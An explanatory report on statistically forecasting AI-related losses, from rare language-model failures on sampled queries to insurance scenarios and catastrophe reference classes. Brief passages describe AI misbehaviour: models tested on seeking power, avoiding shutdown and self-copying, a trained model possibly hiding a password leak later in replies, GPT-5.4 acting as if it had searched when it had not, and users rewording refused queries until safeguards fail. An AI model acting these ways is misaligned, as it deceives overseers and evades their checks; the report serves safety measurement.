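This repair is defensible for about a year ahead. It is also useful for conditional estimates, for example of how large the maximum would be if use doubled while AI systems and their safeguards stayed the same. It can't support a 30-year forecast unless we have reason to expect the risk per use to stay constant.

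### Adding covariates

A covariate model doesn't require the risk per use to be constant. An analyst could write

ln λ_t = a + b ln E_t

where E_t is the amount of use, and estimate b from the record. With b at 1 this is the same as dividing by exposure, while a smaller b allows events to grow more slowly than use.

Many quantities have risen together, including use, agents' abilities, investment and press attention, so each can fit the past well. The choice between them matters only when they begin to diverge. Suppose that in each year of the ten-year record, use grew 4.5-fold, the length of tasks that agents could finish grew eightfold, and the rate of events rose 30%. A model based on use would fit this record perfectly with b at 0.17, and so would a model based on task length with b at 0.13.

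If growth in use slows to 20% a year while task length keeps growing as before, the model based on use predicts that the rate of events will rise 3% a year, and the other predicts 30%. Starting again from one event a year, their medians for the next three years are close, at $0.45 billion and $0.58 billion, but their medians for 30 years are $7 billion and $1.3 trillion.

A quantity that grows 4.5-fold a year, unlike global temperature, exceeds its recorded range almost immediately. A covariate model of AI-enabled incidents therefore seems defensible for projections of up to two or three years, if several plausible covariates give similar estimates.

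### Using only recent years

We could also discard old data, since early AI systems resemble current ones so little. This would reduce the bias those differences cause but leave fewer observations. By the square-root rule used earlier, three annual maxima would give a standard error of about 0.46 on ξ, compared with 0.25 for ten, though in practice three are too few to fit a three-parameter curve at all.

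Recent data also go out of date. If the rate grows by a fraction g each year, the next n years will contain (1 + g)^n times as many events as the last n. At 30% growth, a forecast of the next three years based on the last three will predict fewer than half the events that occur. A ten-year forecast based on the last ten years would be too low by a factor of about 14. If serious events doubled every year, as the index of all incidents roughly did, even a one-year forecast based on the previous year would predict only half the events.

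A one-year horizon suits most insurance, because insurers can change the price at renewal. But Trout and colleagues warn that a customer's risk can shift materially before renewal, as the customer changes its AI systems. They conclude that insurers can't rely only on past losses.

A better compromise may be to estimate the current rate from recent years and the tail from the whole record. This keeps more of the large events, but it assumes that the distribution of sizes stayed the same while the number of events changed. That assumption had some support in research on terrorism.

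### Forecasting under stated scenarios

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, forecast the chance of an attack at least as deadly as the 11 September 2001 attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people by the count they used. Their database contained 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. In the last ten years of that period, the number per year rose from a low of 180 to a high of 3,555, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The share of deadly attacks that killed at least ten people did not rise in this way and averaged about 8%.

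They therefore kept the distribution of attack sizes fixed and varied only the number of attacks. They fitted three tails to attacks with at least ten deaths, because they couldn't tell from the data which was correct. One of these, the power law, corresponds to a ξ of about 0.7. To allow for uncertainty in the parameters, they refitted each tail to thousands of random resamples of the data and averaged the results. They assumed, rather than predicted, a future rate of 400, 2,000 or 10,000 deadly attacks a year, with 2,000 as the status quo. The table shows the chance of at least one attack as deadly as 9/11 anywhere in the world from 2012 to 2021.

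| Deadly attacks a year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| 2,000 | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 82% | 64% |

The calculation resembles the one in the constructed example, since the chance depends on the total number of attacks and the tail of the size distribution. The choice of tail changes the chance by a factor of 2.4 in the middle row, and the choice of attack rate changes it by a factor of eight under the power law.

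No attack of that size occurred in those ten years. Counter Terror Business, summarising the Global Terrorism Index, describes the Hamas-led attack on Israel in October 2023, which killed 1,200 people, as the largest since 9/11. The Islamic State's massacre of cadets at Camp Speicher in Iraq in June 2014 is usually reported to have killed about 1,700, which is also well below 2,749.

It is harder to tell which scenario came closest. The *Global Terrorism Overview* (2020) from START, a University of Maryland research centre, counts nearly 17,000 attacks in 2014 and 8,473 in 2019, including those that killed nobody. For 2016, START's *Overview* (2017) counts 13,488 attacks, of which 45% killed nobody and 6% had no data on deaths. That leaves about 6,600 attacks known to be deadly, which is between the middle and highest scenarios. If that rate had held for all ten years, the lognormal would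 have given a chance of about 50% and the power law about 87%.

But these counts come from a different database, which contains nearly three times as many deadly attacks for the decades up to 2007 as the one used for the forecast. START also changed its collection methods from 2012. Dividing 6,600 by three gives 2,200, close to the middle scenario. The forecast is difficult to score even with the outcome known, because the scenarios didn't specify how to count attacks in another database.

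Ten years without such an attack is weak evidence. Under the power law, the chance of this outcome was 88% in the lowest scenario and 54% in the middle one, so it barely distinguishes them. It counts mainly against the combination of a power law and 10,000 attacks a year, under which its chance was only 6%.

The assumption that attacks are independent is also doubtful. Mohler (2014), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, cites "self-exciting" models of terrorism, in which one attack makes others more likely. If attacks cluster, some decades would be much worse than others, and a decade with no very large attack would be more likely than if attacks were independent with the same long-run average. AI-enabled attacks could cluster too, for instance if criminals copied a successful method.

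Clauset and Woodard point out that their record already includes the effect of past efforts to prevent attacks, so their estimates assume that similar efforts continue. They had 40 years of data and some evidence that attack sizes followed a stable pattern, which made a ten-year conditional forecast reasonable. Neither exists for AI-enabled incidents, so scenarios should vary both the rate of incidents and the tail of the size distribution, and allow for new kinds of event.

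Scenarios can extend to 30 years because each shows only what follows from its own assumptions. Combining them into one probability requires deciding how likely each one is. In the constructed example with ξ = 1, the chance of an event above $100 billion within 30 years is about 1% if the rate falls 10% a year, 3% if it is constant, and more than 99.9% if it rises 30% a year. With equal weights, the overall chance is 35%. If the rising rate gets a weight of 10% and the other two split the rest equally, the overall chance is 12%. Almost all of either figure comes from the weight on the rising rate, which depends on a judgement about future deployment that no one can settle from ten annual maxima.

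## Forecasting a model's rarest failures from a sample of queries

Forecasting is easier for one AI model and a stated number of queries than for 30 years of deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used extreme value theory to try to forecast a model's rare failures from a small test. Developers usually test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, but a popular model then answers billions a day. A test of 1,000 queries will probably miss a failure that occurs on one query in 100,000.

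### A straight line through ten scores

A language model generates its words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. The *elicitation probability* p of a query is the chance that a response to it shows a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous substance. Every query therefore has a numerical size, p, even if the test produces no harmful responses.

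Most of these probabilities are tiny, and none can exceed 1. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each one to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p and has no upper limit. Let S(ψ) be the share of all queries that score above ψ. In a test of m queries, the usual estimate of S at the i-th highest score is i/(m + 1). The method assumes that for high scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. It fits this line by least squares to the ten highest scores. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and converting back gives the forecast probability, p = exp(−e^(−ψ)). In the terms used for floods, this is a threshold method with ξ fixed at zero, the Gumbel case.

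Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is 1%, the tenth-highest is 0.001%, and the eight in between fall on the line. The highest and tenth-highest have scores of −1.53 and −2.44 and estimated S values of about 1/1,000 and 1/100, so a is about −2.5. Every tenfold increase in the number of queries then raises the highest score by 0.92, which divides −ln p by 2.5.

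| Number of queries | Score ψ | −ln p | Forecast for the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −0.61 | 1.84 | 16% |
| 100,000 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 48% |
| 1 million | 1.22 | 0.29 | 74% |
| 1 billion | 3.97 | 0.02 | 98% |

No query in the test had more than a 1% chance of a harmful response, yet the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 is 48%. That forecast is imprecise because it relies on only ten points. Even an ideal estimator of the rate at which scores rise would have a standard error of about a third of the rate. If we fix the line at the highest observed score and vary only its slope, the 95% range for the forecast is 9% to 80%.

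Fixing ξ at zero also hides some uncertainty, as it did in the Gumbel analysis of the rainfall at Maiquetía. A tail fitted through the same highest and tenth-highest scores would give 17% with ξ at −0.2 and 90% with ξ at 0.2. Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel case partly by analogy with the smooth improvement of language models during training, which offers some support for it but doesn't derive it.

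*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) offers some support from a different measurement, the toxicity of four models' responses to 30,000 prompts. On the raw scale from 0 to 1, ξ appeared to be between 0.9 and 1.2. After a transformation that removes the limits at 0 and 1, it was between −0.18 and 0, though two of the four confidence intervals still excluded zero. Zhou also found that small samples can mislead. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model seemed to raise ξ by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. The pilot used the 100 highest scores, ten times as many as the straight-line method uses.

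### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries about each one. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. They drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, made forecasts from them, and compared the forecasts with results on separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

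They also studied choices that a model's developer wouldn't want it to make. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Here the 100,000 inputs were system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives a model) for jobs such as sales or medical advice.

As a baseline, Jones and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the test set. They call this the log-normal method. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

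| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: probability for the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one target response | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Unwanted choices: probability for the riskiest system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Unwanted choices: share of system prompts above 50% | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The straight line did better in every row, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. According to the paper, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Larger test sets helped, and 86% of the misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. The errors for system prompts were very small partly because the probabilities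 were much larger, which leaves less room for a big ratio. For the averaged answers to ten questions, the log-normal method had a slightly smaller error in probability (0.06 against 0.07).

The third row matters most for a developer who can't accept even one failure. If query i has elicitation probability p_i, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)...(1 − p_n). If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million risk, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. The forecasts for this row ran from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000, the largest deployment in the study.

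Most of the misuse results use the probability that a model will produce one fixed sentence containing the harmful information. Researchers can calculate this directly from the model's word probabilities, but the model can give the same information in many other ways. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of information. For deployments of up to 10,000 queries, the method's forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest probability in the test set as the forecast gave an error of a factor of three. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test set but above 50% in the deployment, the method correctly predicted that it would pass 50% in 75% of cases.

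Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It samples from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. The method requires access to the model's internal weights and an AI judge that reliably recognises harmful responses. The paper also shows that one response per query isn't enough. When Llama-3.1-8B was given 313 harmful queries once each, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them, but over 10,000 attempts per query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

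Angell and colleagues also used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded queries to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. This is a much easier test than extrapolating a hundredfold. The split was also random, so different wordings of the same request probably appeared in both parts.

### Too high on average, too low on real prompts

In the misuse experiments, the straight-line forecast for the riskiest query was too low 34% of the time, against 72% for the log-normal method, so it was usually too high, which is the safer direction. Schwarzer and Niekum explain part of this bias in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026). The straight-line method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event. That is the score's average survival probability, but the line uses the logarithm of the probability, whose average corresponds to about one in 1,780. The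 method therefore plots the highest score as more common than it should, which tends to make the forecast rise too fast. Other estimates of the survival probability S can remove this bias, but not the random error from having only ten points.

The remaining errors depend on the model's tail, with forecasts too low if it is heavier than the line implies and too high if it is lighter. Forecasts can also be too low because the test set lacks a rare kind of query. For example, if one query in 10,000 uses an unusually effective trick, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. The line then describes only the other queries, much as a curve fitted to Maiquetía's ordinary storms was little help in predicting the type that caused the disaster.

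Schwarzer and Niekum observed this failure with prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen because its error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues generated all their queries about each substance by giving one model the same instructions, so those queries were probably more alike than queries from real users.

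### The same model and the same queries

Stationarity here means that every query comes from the same probability distribution and that the same model answers it under the same conditions. Time matters only if the distribution, the model or the conditions change. Jones and colleagues ensured stationarity by drawing the test and deployment sets from one pool. Their results are therefore evidence about the straight line, but not about whether stationarity holds after release.

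The condition fails most obviously when a new model version is released. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations across four releases. The rate of hateful content per 100,000 responses was 11 for GPT-5, 38 for GPT-5.1, 18 for GPT-5.2 and 39 for GPT-5.4. Rates also changed while a single version was in use. For the median category of misbehaviour, they varied more within a version than between neighbouring versions, although OpenAI's adjustments to the models' instructions may explain some of the variation within a version.

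Still, conditions don't always change much. To predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave, Williams and colleagues took recent conversations and had the new model write the next response. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, this method predicted no better overall than assuming GPT-5.2's rates would continue. It beat that assumption mainly where rates had changed by at least half. But these behaviours are common enough to count directly, and the study provides little evidence on whether the extreme tail is equally stable.

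Tools make it harder to reproduce the conditions of deployment. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of that error came from differences between the test environment and the real one, not from a change in what users asked. New tools can also create failures that would not appear in any earlier conversation.

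Users who adapt their queries are a more serious problem for estimates of the tail. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful queries in 25 ways without trying to defeat any safeguards. The chance of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude, and in one case rose from about one in 8 million to 28%. The forecast assumes that queries are drawn at random, but someone who keeps rewording a refused request is looking for a version that works. If they publish one, a query that was one in a million can become common within days.

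Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of queries can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used artificial prompts to estimate how often 12 models produce extremely long or repetitive responses. They found that the probabilities varied substantially with the method of generating the prompts, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. The same caution applies to work on still rarer outputs, such as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which deals with probabilities as low as one in a billion.

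Such a forecast is therefore most useful shortly after a test, and developers can repeat it whenever the model or its users change. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast continuously during deployment. This would catch gradual changes, but it wouldn't extend the forecast to models that don't exist yet.

### Training a model so that its tail can be forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum make forecasts more accurate by changing the model rather than the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They fit the straight line to the test set, measure how far its forecasts are from the highest risk scores in the deployment, and adjust the model to reduce that error. Training could also reduce the error by making the model riskier, so they block adjustments that would directly raise a query's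 risk score. They also add a penalty to keep the model's ordinary behaviour close to the original.

An experiment tested this on a small language model instructed to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were much stronger attacks than the rest, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, and so the error itself by a factor of nearly eight. Training the model directly to leak less, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. Both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude.

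In the second setting, a simulated agent crossed a grid while avoiding traps. The squared error fell by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from training the agent to perform well. Adding a correction to the forecasts raised these factors to 52 and 26, respectively.

Part of the improvement comes from squeezing the scores closer together, which makes errors smaller without making the tail straighter. In a harder version of the password game, the method reduced the squared error by a factor of 185. But when Schwarzer and Niekum rescaled the scores to roughly the spread expected of a straightened version of the original tail, the squared error was about five times larger than before training. They treat this rescaling only as a diagnostic, since a developer may welcome lower and more tightly grouped risks. A gentler version of the training, which keeps the scores and their spread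 near the original, reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts.

Training a model to lower a score can also teach it to do so without behaving better. The password score covers only the first word of a reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained version in none.

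None of the trained models had more than 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable systems have, and most of the tasks were artificial. When the test set contained only mild attacks and the deployment contained only stronger ones, the squared error before training was more than four times larger. Training still fixed most of this, but it required samples of the stronger attacks, which a developer can't collect before someone has invented those attacks.

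### From the chance of a failure to the size of the harm

These methods forecast how often a model will behave in a certain way, but they don't forecast the resulting damage. A harmful answer that may have no consequences when a curious student gets it could contribute to many deaths if a capable attacker gets it. Giving an existing model tools to move money or change software could also raise the largest loss, even if every elicitation probability stayed the same.

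In the constructed example of losses above $100 million, a forecast of failures could help estimate λ, the yearly number of such events. The analyst would also need to know what share of failures cause losses that large and how the sizes of those losses are distributed. The ξ of the elicitation scores can't replace the ξ of the losses, because the two describe different quantities.

Eshra and colleagues measure severity as the number of words or word fragments in the model's response, which they can count directly. The financial cost of a bad answer or action, however, depends on what people and other systems do next, so even a perfect forecast of the model's responses would leave most of the loss distribution unknown.

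## Estimating AI catastrophe losses from scenarios and borrowed data

When the record of losses is short or empty, some analysts describe an imaginary disaster in detail and ask specialists how likely it is and what it would cost. Others use data from a similar activity or from past catastrophes. These methods can cover kinds of event that have never happened, but they rely on judgements that can change the estimate as much as the shape parameter ξ does.

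### Writing the disaster before pricing it

The US Treasury's terrorism insurance programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The Treasury specifies the amount of explosive, the wind and the contaminated area, and insurers estimate the property damage, business interruption and nearby workers' medical costs.

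*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar exercise for AI. One group would write a detailed story of a catastrophe. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, would separately estimate how often such an event happens and how much it costs. The organisers would publish the story and the estimates, then start again with a new story. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway.

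The writers and underwriters are separate groups because people who have spent weeks imagining a disaster may come to think it likely. Underwriters can read the story sceptically and give it a very low frequency. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the process could greatly overstate a risk if the underwriters share the writers' alarm, especially in early rounds, when a single estimate has the most influence.

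Their model sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Losses of each kind k follow a compound Poisson process. The number of events in T years, N, is random with an average of λ_k T, and each event has a random loss Z with an average of m_k. The total loss is

X(T) = Z_1 + Z_2 + ... + Z_N

and the expected loss per year is λ_k × m_k. (The paper writes the average loss as ξ, but it has nothing to do with the shape parameter.) Adding up λ_k × m_k over all observed and imagined kinds gives the "process-knowable risk estimate". For observed events, λ_k and m_k come from the record. For imagined ones, both come from the underwriters. The Treasury's exercise is a precedent for only half of this, since it asks insurers for losses and not for frequencies.

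The paper also proves that an analyst who doesn't speculate will underestimate the risk. If this analyst thinks of risk k with probability π_k, the estimate is too low by (1 − π_k)λ_k m_k on average. However, the proof measures the error against the underwriters' own estimates, so it shows that speculation adds risks to the total, but not that the new total is more accurate. An extension allows for mistakes in the underwriters' loss estimates, but assumes that these mistakes average zero. The model also requires a finite average loss, which the fitted cyber-loss tails with ξ above 1 don't have.

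### Three scenarios over 30 years

An expected yearly loss helps set a premium, but it does not estimate the worst incident. With one more assumption, the same inputs can be used to estimate the largest loss over the horizon. The frequencies and losses in this example are invented.

| Scenario | Frequency | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud campaign using cloned voices | once in 5 years | $2 billion | $0.4 billion |
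| Hidden flaw spread by a popular coding assistant | once in 50 years | $40 billion | $0.8 billion |
| AI-assisted attack that disables a power grid for weeks | once in 1,000 years | $1 trillion | $1 billion |

The total is $2.2 billion a year. Almost half comes from the grid attack, which has only a 3% chance of happening in 30 years.

The largest loss also depends on how widely losses spread around their average. Suppose every scenario has a Pareto tail with ξ = 0.5. The average loss is then twice the smallest possible loss L_k, so L_k is $1 billion, $20 billion and $500 billion for the three scenarios. A loss exceeds z with probability (L_k/z)² if z is above L_k, and with certainty if z is below it. Multiplying these probabilities by 30λ_k and summing gives E(z), the expected number of losses above z in 30 years. As in the earlier constructed example, the chance that no loss exceeds z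 is exp{−E(z)}. For a 10% chance of a loss above z, E(z) must equal −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. For z between $20 billion and $500 billion, the frauds contribute 6/z² to E(z) and the coding assistant contributes 240/z², with z in billions. The grid attack contributes a constant 0.03, because all its losses exceed z in this range. Solving 246/z² + 0.03 = 0.105 gives a z of about $57 billion. The table repeats the calculation with different frequencies and gives the results in billions of dollars.

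| Change to the inputs | Median largest loss | 10% chance of a larger loss | 1% chance of a larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 57 | 880 |
| Frauds ten times as frequent | 21 | 63 | 880 |
| Assistant flaw ten times as frequent | 60 | 180 | 990 |
| Grid attack ten times as frequent | 25 | 850 | 2,700 |
| Grid attack a tenth as frequent | 8.2 | 49 | 190 |
| Grid attack left out | 8.0 | 48 | 160 |

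The rare outcomes depend most on the frequency of the grid attack and hardly at all on the frequency of fraud, which is the easiest of these inputs to measure. Experience can do little to correct an estimate of the grid attack's frequency, because the probability of thirty years without such an attack is 97% if the true frequency is once in 1,000 years and 99.7% if it is once in 10,000.

The overall tail here depends mostly on which scenarios are listed and how often they happen, and less on the tail within each scenario. Raising ξ to 0.8 while keeping average losses the same lowers the 10% level only from $57 billion to $50 billion.

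The example also assumes that the frequencies stay constant for 30 years. If all three grew by 5% a year, the 10% level would roughly double, to $118 billion. Scenarios therefore don't avoid the problem of stationarity, although an analyst can give each one its own trend.

### Borrowing a loss distribution

Instead of inventing losses, an analyst can take them from an activity that AI is replacing. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls the result a "lookalike" distribution. If F is the distribution of delays or losses in the older activity, the version for AI is

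F_AI(t) = (1 − ε)F(t) + εF_Z(t)

With probability 1 − ε, the AI system behaves like the technology it replaced. With a small probability ε, it fails in a new way, and the loss is drawn from F_Z, a heavy-tailed distribution such as the generalized Pareto. Experts set initial values for ε and the shape parameter ξ, and analysts revise them as data arrive. Perrier also describes a simpler method in which analysts start with the older technology's loss distribution, refit it to the AI system's results, and switch to a heavier-tailed form if the fit becomes poor.

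In a simulation of a delivery business, AI takes over demand forecasting, warehouse picking and delivery, with about a 2% chance of failure. In one version, the average cost falls from 13.0 to 11.8 (in arbitrary units), and the chance of a cost above 30 falls from 17% to 5%. But the average of the worst 5% of outcomes rises from 50 to 63. A company that tracked only typical costs would miss this increase.

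This pattern comes from the assumptions rather than from observed AI failures, and a second version with different assumptions also gives a higher average cost. One assumption doesn't have the effect Perrier intended. The rare "extreme" forecasting errors average 3.7, less than the standard deviation of 10 for ordinary errors, so the heavier tail must come from the other two stages.

At high levels, the distribution of the largest loss depends almost entirely on the tail of the borrowed distribution F_Z and the number of new failures, so doubling ε has the same effect on the maximum as doubling the number of events. New data will improve the experts' choice of ξ only slowly. With ε at 2%, 100 uses of the system produce about two failures, far too few to estimate a tail.

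### Counting past catastrophes and inventions

A reference class is a set of past events that resemble the one in question, and their frequency gives a starting estimate of its probability. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. The rate for events that kill at least 10% is about 0.2% a year. The probability that an event kills at least a share r of the population is proportional to 1/r, so the tail has a ξ of about 1. If these rates held for the next 30 years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 45% at the 1% level and 6% at the 10% level.

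All 11 were wars, famines or epidemics, so the rate includes no catastrophe caused by a new technology. Steinhardt answers the objection that the modern world is too different by asking what is new about it. Many past technologies caused no catastrophe on this scale, so another new technology shouldn't raise the estimate much by itself. It matters more whether the technology shares properties with past causes, such as the ability to copy itself or to coordinate in pursuit of power. AI shares several of these properties, which is a reason for concern, but how much they raise the risk can't be estimated from the historical rate.

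The rate in these data appears to rise in the 1500s and the 1900s, probably because historians recorded more of what happened, and it has been much lower since about 1960. An analyst has to decide whether the lower rate will last, which is another assumption about stationarity.

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, uses reference classes to estimate the chance that AI more capable than humans causes human extinction by 2070. One class contains past inventions that people at the time could reasonably have feared would end humanity. None did. Starting from a standard prior that treats extinction and survival symmetrically (the Jeffreys prior), the estimated chance for the next such invention after n harmless ones is

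1/(2 + 2n)

A second formula gives an upper bound, the highest risk at which n harmless inventions in a row would still have a 1% chance:

1 − 0.01^(1/n)

With nine past inventions, the estimate is 5% and the bound is 40%. Counting inventions differently gives 0.6% to 6.3% for the estimate over 50 years, and 6% to 49% for the bound. Freitas-Groff expects the estimates to be too high, because the formula starts at 50% when there are no inventions to count.

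Other reference classes give very different estimates. The spread of humans wiped out about two thirds of the genera of large mammals and other megafauna, while the estimated risk of human extinction from an asteroid or a supernova is tiny. Combining the classes in different ways gives estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Critics call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks whichever class supports its view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a high or low number. This reply is fair, but with a range that wide, the estimate still depends mostly on which class is chosen.

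Freitas-Groff also tried to extrapolate directly from deaths in the AI Incident Database. Probably fewer than ten incidents had killed anyone, and none of the distributions passed a test of fit. The estimated chance that a critical incident would kill everyone ranged from zero to about 13 in a million, depending on the distribution. Freitas-Groff describes the fit as tenuous and treats this class as uninformative about extinction.

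### Four thousand firms and one coding assistant

The reinsurer Gen Re argued in August 2026 that some AI losses have no usable probability. Its invented example is an insurer that has 10,000 cyber policies, each paying at most $2 million, and collects $150 million a year in premiums. About 2% of customers suffer an ordinary incident each year, at an average cost of $250,000, so the insurer expects 200 claims and $50 million in losses. It has years of data on such claims and can price them.

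But 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant. An attacker tampers with the assistant's underlying model so that the code it recommends contains a hidden way in. No insurer's records include an event like this, and Gen Re argues that any probability would therefore be an assumption. The insurer can still calculate the most it would have to pay. For 4,000 customers at $2 million each, this is $8 billion, or more than 50 years of premiums. If the contracts limited payment for failures of shared software to $100,000 per customer, the maximum would fall to $400 million.

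Gen Re has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells cover to insurers and gains from contracts that limit what they can claim. Such a limit does reduce the insurer's payments, but not the damage. If it is lowered from $8 billion to $400 million, customers bear the difference. The $8 billion is a sum of policy limits, not an estimate of the harm, so neither figure is an upper bound on the losses from the incident.

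The example does explain why a good record of ordinary claims can be so misleading. Ordinary incidents happen to one customer at a time, so they average out. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give a formula for a shared failure, which doesn't average out. If the common model fails with probability q, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches

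q(1 − q)(S − I)²

as the number of policies grows, where S is the expected loss per policy when the shared model fails and I is the expected loss when it doesn't.

For the 4,000 customers in Gen Re's example, I is $5,000 and S could be as high as $2 million. With ordinary incidents alone, the average loss per policy has a standard deviation of about $550. With q at 1% a year, the shared failure raises this to about $200,000, and adding more customers who use the same assistant doesn't reduce it. The 1% is an assumption, and Gen Re believes nobody can know the true value of q.

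Insurers seem reluctant to take on this risk. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, used public documents to compare 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found no product that covered the accumulated losses one underlying model could cause across many insured companies. They argue that such losses are neither independent nor limited in size, and that customers wouldn't pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case. A catastrophe bond, which passes extreme losses to investors, would need a measurable trigger, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and nobody has agreed on one for AI.

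### How good are the judgements?

Lists of scenarios leave out events that nobody imagined. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviewed how insurers had priced rare disasters and found that this was their main weakness. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, and then faced $32.5 billion in claims from the attacks. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, but insurers of business interruption took heavy losses because they had not foreseen long lockdowns.

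Carpenter and colleagues reply that even a biased set of scenarios is better than none, provided people keep adding to it. In the three-scenario example, leaving out the grid attack lowers the 1% level from $880 billion to $160 billion, so finding one missing scenario can change the estimate greatly. But the paper acknowledges that a long list can also make people overconfident about what it leaves out. Scenario writers may favour dramatic events or ones that resemble past disasters. Published scenarios could also help attackers, or show a misaligned AI system which actions people are ready to detect.

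Steinhardt raises a different objection, that most stories are far too specific to be probable. A bomb exploding at a particular street corner at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday has a probability close to zero. The detail helps underwriters estimate the loss, but they need a frequency for the whole class of similar attacks, and someone has to decide how wide that class is. If two classes overlap, adding their frequencies counts some events twice.

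Trout lists predictions of catastrophic cyber losses in the United States that range from $24 billion to $1.1 trillion. Much of that gap exists because the lower figure covers only insured losses, while the higher one covers damage to the economy over five years. Trout thinks the remaining disagreement may be no more than a factor of ten. But in the three-scenario example, a tenfold change in one scenario's frequency moved the 10% level from $57 billion to $850 billion.

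Underwriters have sometimes estimated risk more accurately than official experts. A 1981 study of American nuclear insurance used premiums to infer that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years, while the official estimate was once in 20,000. A later study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. However, premiums usually include a margin for uncertainty and profit, so the insurers may have expected fewer accidents than the premiums implied. Trout also works for a company that insures AI.

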